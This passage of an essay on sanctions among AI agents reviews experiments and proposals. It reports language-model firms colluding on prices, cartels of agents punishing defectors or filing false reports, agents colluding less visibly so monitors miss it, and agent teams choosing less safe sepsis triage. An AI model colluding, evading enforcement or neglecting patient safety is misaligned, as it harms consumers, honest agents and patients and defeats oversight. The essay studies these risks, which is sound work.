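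Suppose an agent gains 12 by breaking a rule and the penalty is 20. An institution that punishes 90 percent of violators and wrongly punishes 10 percent of other agents deters violations, because breaking the rule raises an agent's expected penalty by 0.8 × 20 = 16, which is more than the gain. If the institution wrongly punishes 40 percent, the expected penalty rises by only 10, and agents benefit from breaking the rule. A penalty of 30 would restore deterrence, but obedient agents would then lose 12 each on average, as much as a violator gains. If violators are punished no more often than others, no penalty is large enough. Punishment can therefore work despite some errors, but it has to fall on violators clearly more often than on others. Fake reviews narrow the difference between the two rates.

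Civic norms only partly explain whom people punish, because the rules and the make-up of the group also matter. In the sixteen-city experiment, people punished contributors more where civic norms were weaker. But in Leiden, mixing students from two courses made punishment less well targeted, and in Valencia, a change in the payoffs removed most antisocial punishment.

The evidence that AI agents differ in whom they punish is weak. Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes punished different targets, but their targets also changed with the name of the penalty, so the models may not have applied a consistent standard for who deserved it. They were also much less capable than the agents that would use the institutions described here. More capable models have often punished so rarely that there was little data on whom they target.

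Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would follow only where the agents themselves choose whom to punish. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested an institution where the agents do not make that choice. Two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of several products to sell. Both could sell at higher prices by leaving some products to each other. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions: with no rules, with a written ban on collusion, and with an enforced rulebook. To enforce the rulebook, one program checked public market results for signs of collusion and another imposed the listed penalties. The rulebook also set out how a firm could return to good standing. The design, which keeps the rules in a public record outside the agents' reasoning, comes from a companion paper with the same main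 title, *Institutional AI* (2026).

Severe collusion occurred in 45 of the 90 runs without rules and in 5 of the 90 with enforcement. The written ban alone brought no reliable improvement. The same models played in every condition, so the institution suppressed their tendency to collude instead of magnifying it. This is the best evidence against the amplifier argument for AI agents, and it resembles what happened when New York began to enforce its parking rules against diplomats. In both cases the norms came from outside, here from the people who wrote the rulebook. However, the enforcement program and the researchers both judged collusion by market results, so both could have missed firms that colluded in a less visible way.

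The argument is stronger for institutions that rely on reports, ratings or votes. In *TRUST* (2026), a proposed system for auditing AI services, human auditors risk losing part of their deposit when their vote disagrees with the consensus. An auditor who thinks the majority is wrong does better by voting with it, so the penalty protects the majority's opinion even when it is wrong.

### Changing the agents or limiting their power

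Developers can retrain their models, an option governments don't have with citizens. In the fishery, training on invented documents about users was enough to change how much an agent caught. If developers could reliably teach agents to recognise wrongdoing, an institution that amplified the agents' judgement would be useful. But each developer can train only its own models, and an open market also includes models from other developers.

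People could also keep the power to punish for themselves. Idowu and colleagues point out that a large system might involve millions of interactions a day, far too many for people to review. Blycha and colleagues would send a person only the cases that the contracts cannot settle, and would limit how many of these an agent can raise. They concede that the person might approve a request without properly considering it, though the system would record who approved it. People are probably better placed to write the rules and hear appeals than to judge every case.

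Rules can also restrict who may be punished and for what, as the students at Brown voted to do. The enforcement program in the market experiment could impose only penalties listed in the rulebook. Such limits are most reliable when a computer can detect the breach. A computer can check whether a payment exceeded a limit, but judging whether a message was misleading requires interpretation. If another model does the interpreting, that model's dispositions again affect enforcement.

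Using several models to judge a case helps less if they are copies of one another. If three independent reviewers each miss 10 percent of breaches, all three will miss a given breach only 0.1 percent of the time. If they are copies that make identical mistakes, all three will miss it 10 percent of the time. Blycha and colleagues cite research in which language models recognised their own outputs and scored them more favourably than those of other models. They therefore want to spread safeguards across different models and organisations. Shared errors strengthen the amplifier argument, because a unanimous verdict from copies may add little evidence beyond the verdict of one model.

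Exclusion weakens the argument because removing cheats changes the mix of dispositions and leaves a more honest population, much as selection among institutions can spread a better rule. This works only if the cheats stay out. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer could change 1 percent of a banned model's parameters and bring it back under a new name. In Blycha and colleagues' design, the registrar would refuse new registrations from an owner whose agents had lost their authority, but this protects only organisations that refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Exclusion also makes misdirected punishment more harmful, because each honest agent banned on a competitor's false report leaves the population less honest.

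### When agents enforce a harmful rule

A cartel, like a good institution, needs members who can detect and punish cheating, but in a cartel the cheat is the firm that cuts its prices. Idowu and colleagues warn that colluding agents may learn to identify and punish members that defect, which would discourage confessions. Under ERC-8004, a cartel could damage a price-cutter's rating for a few cents per review. Under the BaMbuti-style sanction, its members could report the price-cutter for an invented breach, and verification would be the main protection against such false reports.

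This is the danger that Boyd and Richerson identified, that punishment can stabilise almost any rule. Public records make agents accountable, but they also help a cartel check that its members are keeping to their agreement. The European Commission faced the same problem with container shipping companies, and got them to stop publishing their future price intentions because the announcements may have helped them coordinate. For AI agents, Idowu and colleagues suggest sealed offers and identities that change over time. But changing identities make agents less accountable, since an agent can't easily build up a reputation and a ban on it would be hard to enforce.

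Blycha and colleagues also let the parties to a contract choose how much of their dealings the enforcement system can access. In the most private setting, the system can't detect patterns that appear only in the content of transactions, which could well include price-fixing.

### A safety lead and a written specification

Sanctions may not be the best way to improve what a group of agents does. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents that shared a goal and ran on the same Claude model. In the main experiment, a manager and eight programmers built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was meant to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. With 28 cases among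 100 test patients, reaching the safety target meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

Teams made choices that were less safe than a single agent's, so good individual conduct did not reliably carry over to the group. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and only 1 to 5 points for the other two models.

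Mutual critique did not reliably close the gap. Programmers could not finish a task until a reviewer approved it, which gave reviewers a mild sanctioning power. Review made little difference even when reviewers were told to focus on the safety of the whole system. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried a safety lead, a programmer who was responsible for the safety of the finished software and could change any part of it. They also had the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Each measure helped some models, but only the two together worked reliably.

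The table shows how much higher each arrangement's sepsis detection rate was than the ordinary team's, in percentage points averaged across models. The last column shows the difference that remained after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole system, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
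|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both | 32 | 12 |

The lead seems to have worked mostly by making someone responsible for checking. In ordinary teams, agents tended to keep to their own part of the software and leave wider problems to others. The specification hardly changed how often anyone checked, but probably made the programmers more cautious in their own work. In a second task, building a news recommender, the combination was again the most reliable, but diffusion of responsibility explained its advantage less clearly.

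The specification is close to a norm, because it states what everyone should aim for and carries no penalty. The lead is an institution, because it is a role with defined authority to fix mistakes, though not to punish them. The arrangement that worked reliably combined the two. It did about as well as a single agent reminded of its responsibility for safety, so it seems to have restored a disposition the models already had, which fits the amplifier reading. However, that disposition achieved little in a team until someone organised the work differently. To test the creator reading, researchers could give the same lead and specification to agents that choose badly even when they work alone.

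### What to build first

If the amplifier reading is right, a model would need the right dispositions before it got the power to report or punish others. Its developer would test for them by showing it cases with known answers and measuring how often it punishes violators (p in the formula above) and how often it punishes agents that obeyed (q). A model that could not tell violators from agents that obeyed would not get the power, however well it behaved in other ways.

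If the creator reading is right, institutions come first, and some of the proposals take this view. Blycha and colleagues say their architecture does not depend on agents being benevolent. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) argues that AI governance must rely entirely on formal penalties, because nobody can assume that agents have reliably internalised values. On this reading, early work would go into giving agents lasting identities and setting up independent checks and appeals. Developers would also need to find out whether agents still follow the rules after penalties end. If they do not, enforcement has to be permanent, and an agent that finds a gap in it has no other reason to follow the rules.

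If institutions depend on agents' dispositions but can also change how agents act on them, institutions and dispositions have to be developed together. Developers would test a model in the team and role it will have, because its behaviour when tested alone is a poor guide to its behaviour in a group. Agents could start with the power to report and fix problems, because mistakes in doing so are usually easier to undo than a wrongful ban. They would get the power to exclude others only after their error rates had stayed low in the same team and role, including when they worked with copies of themselves.
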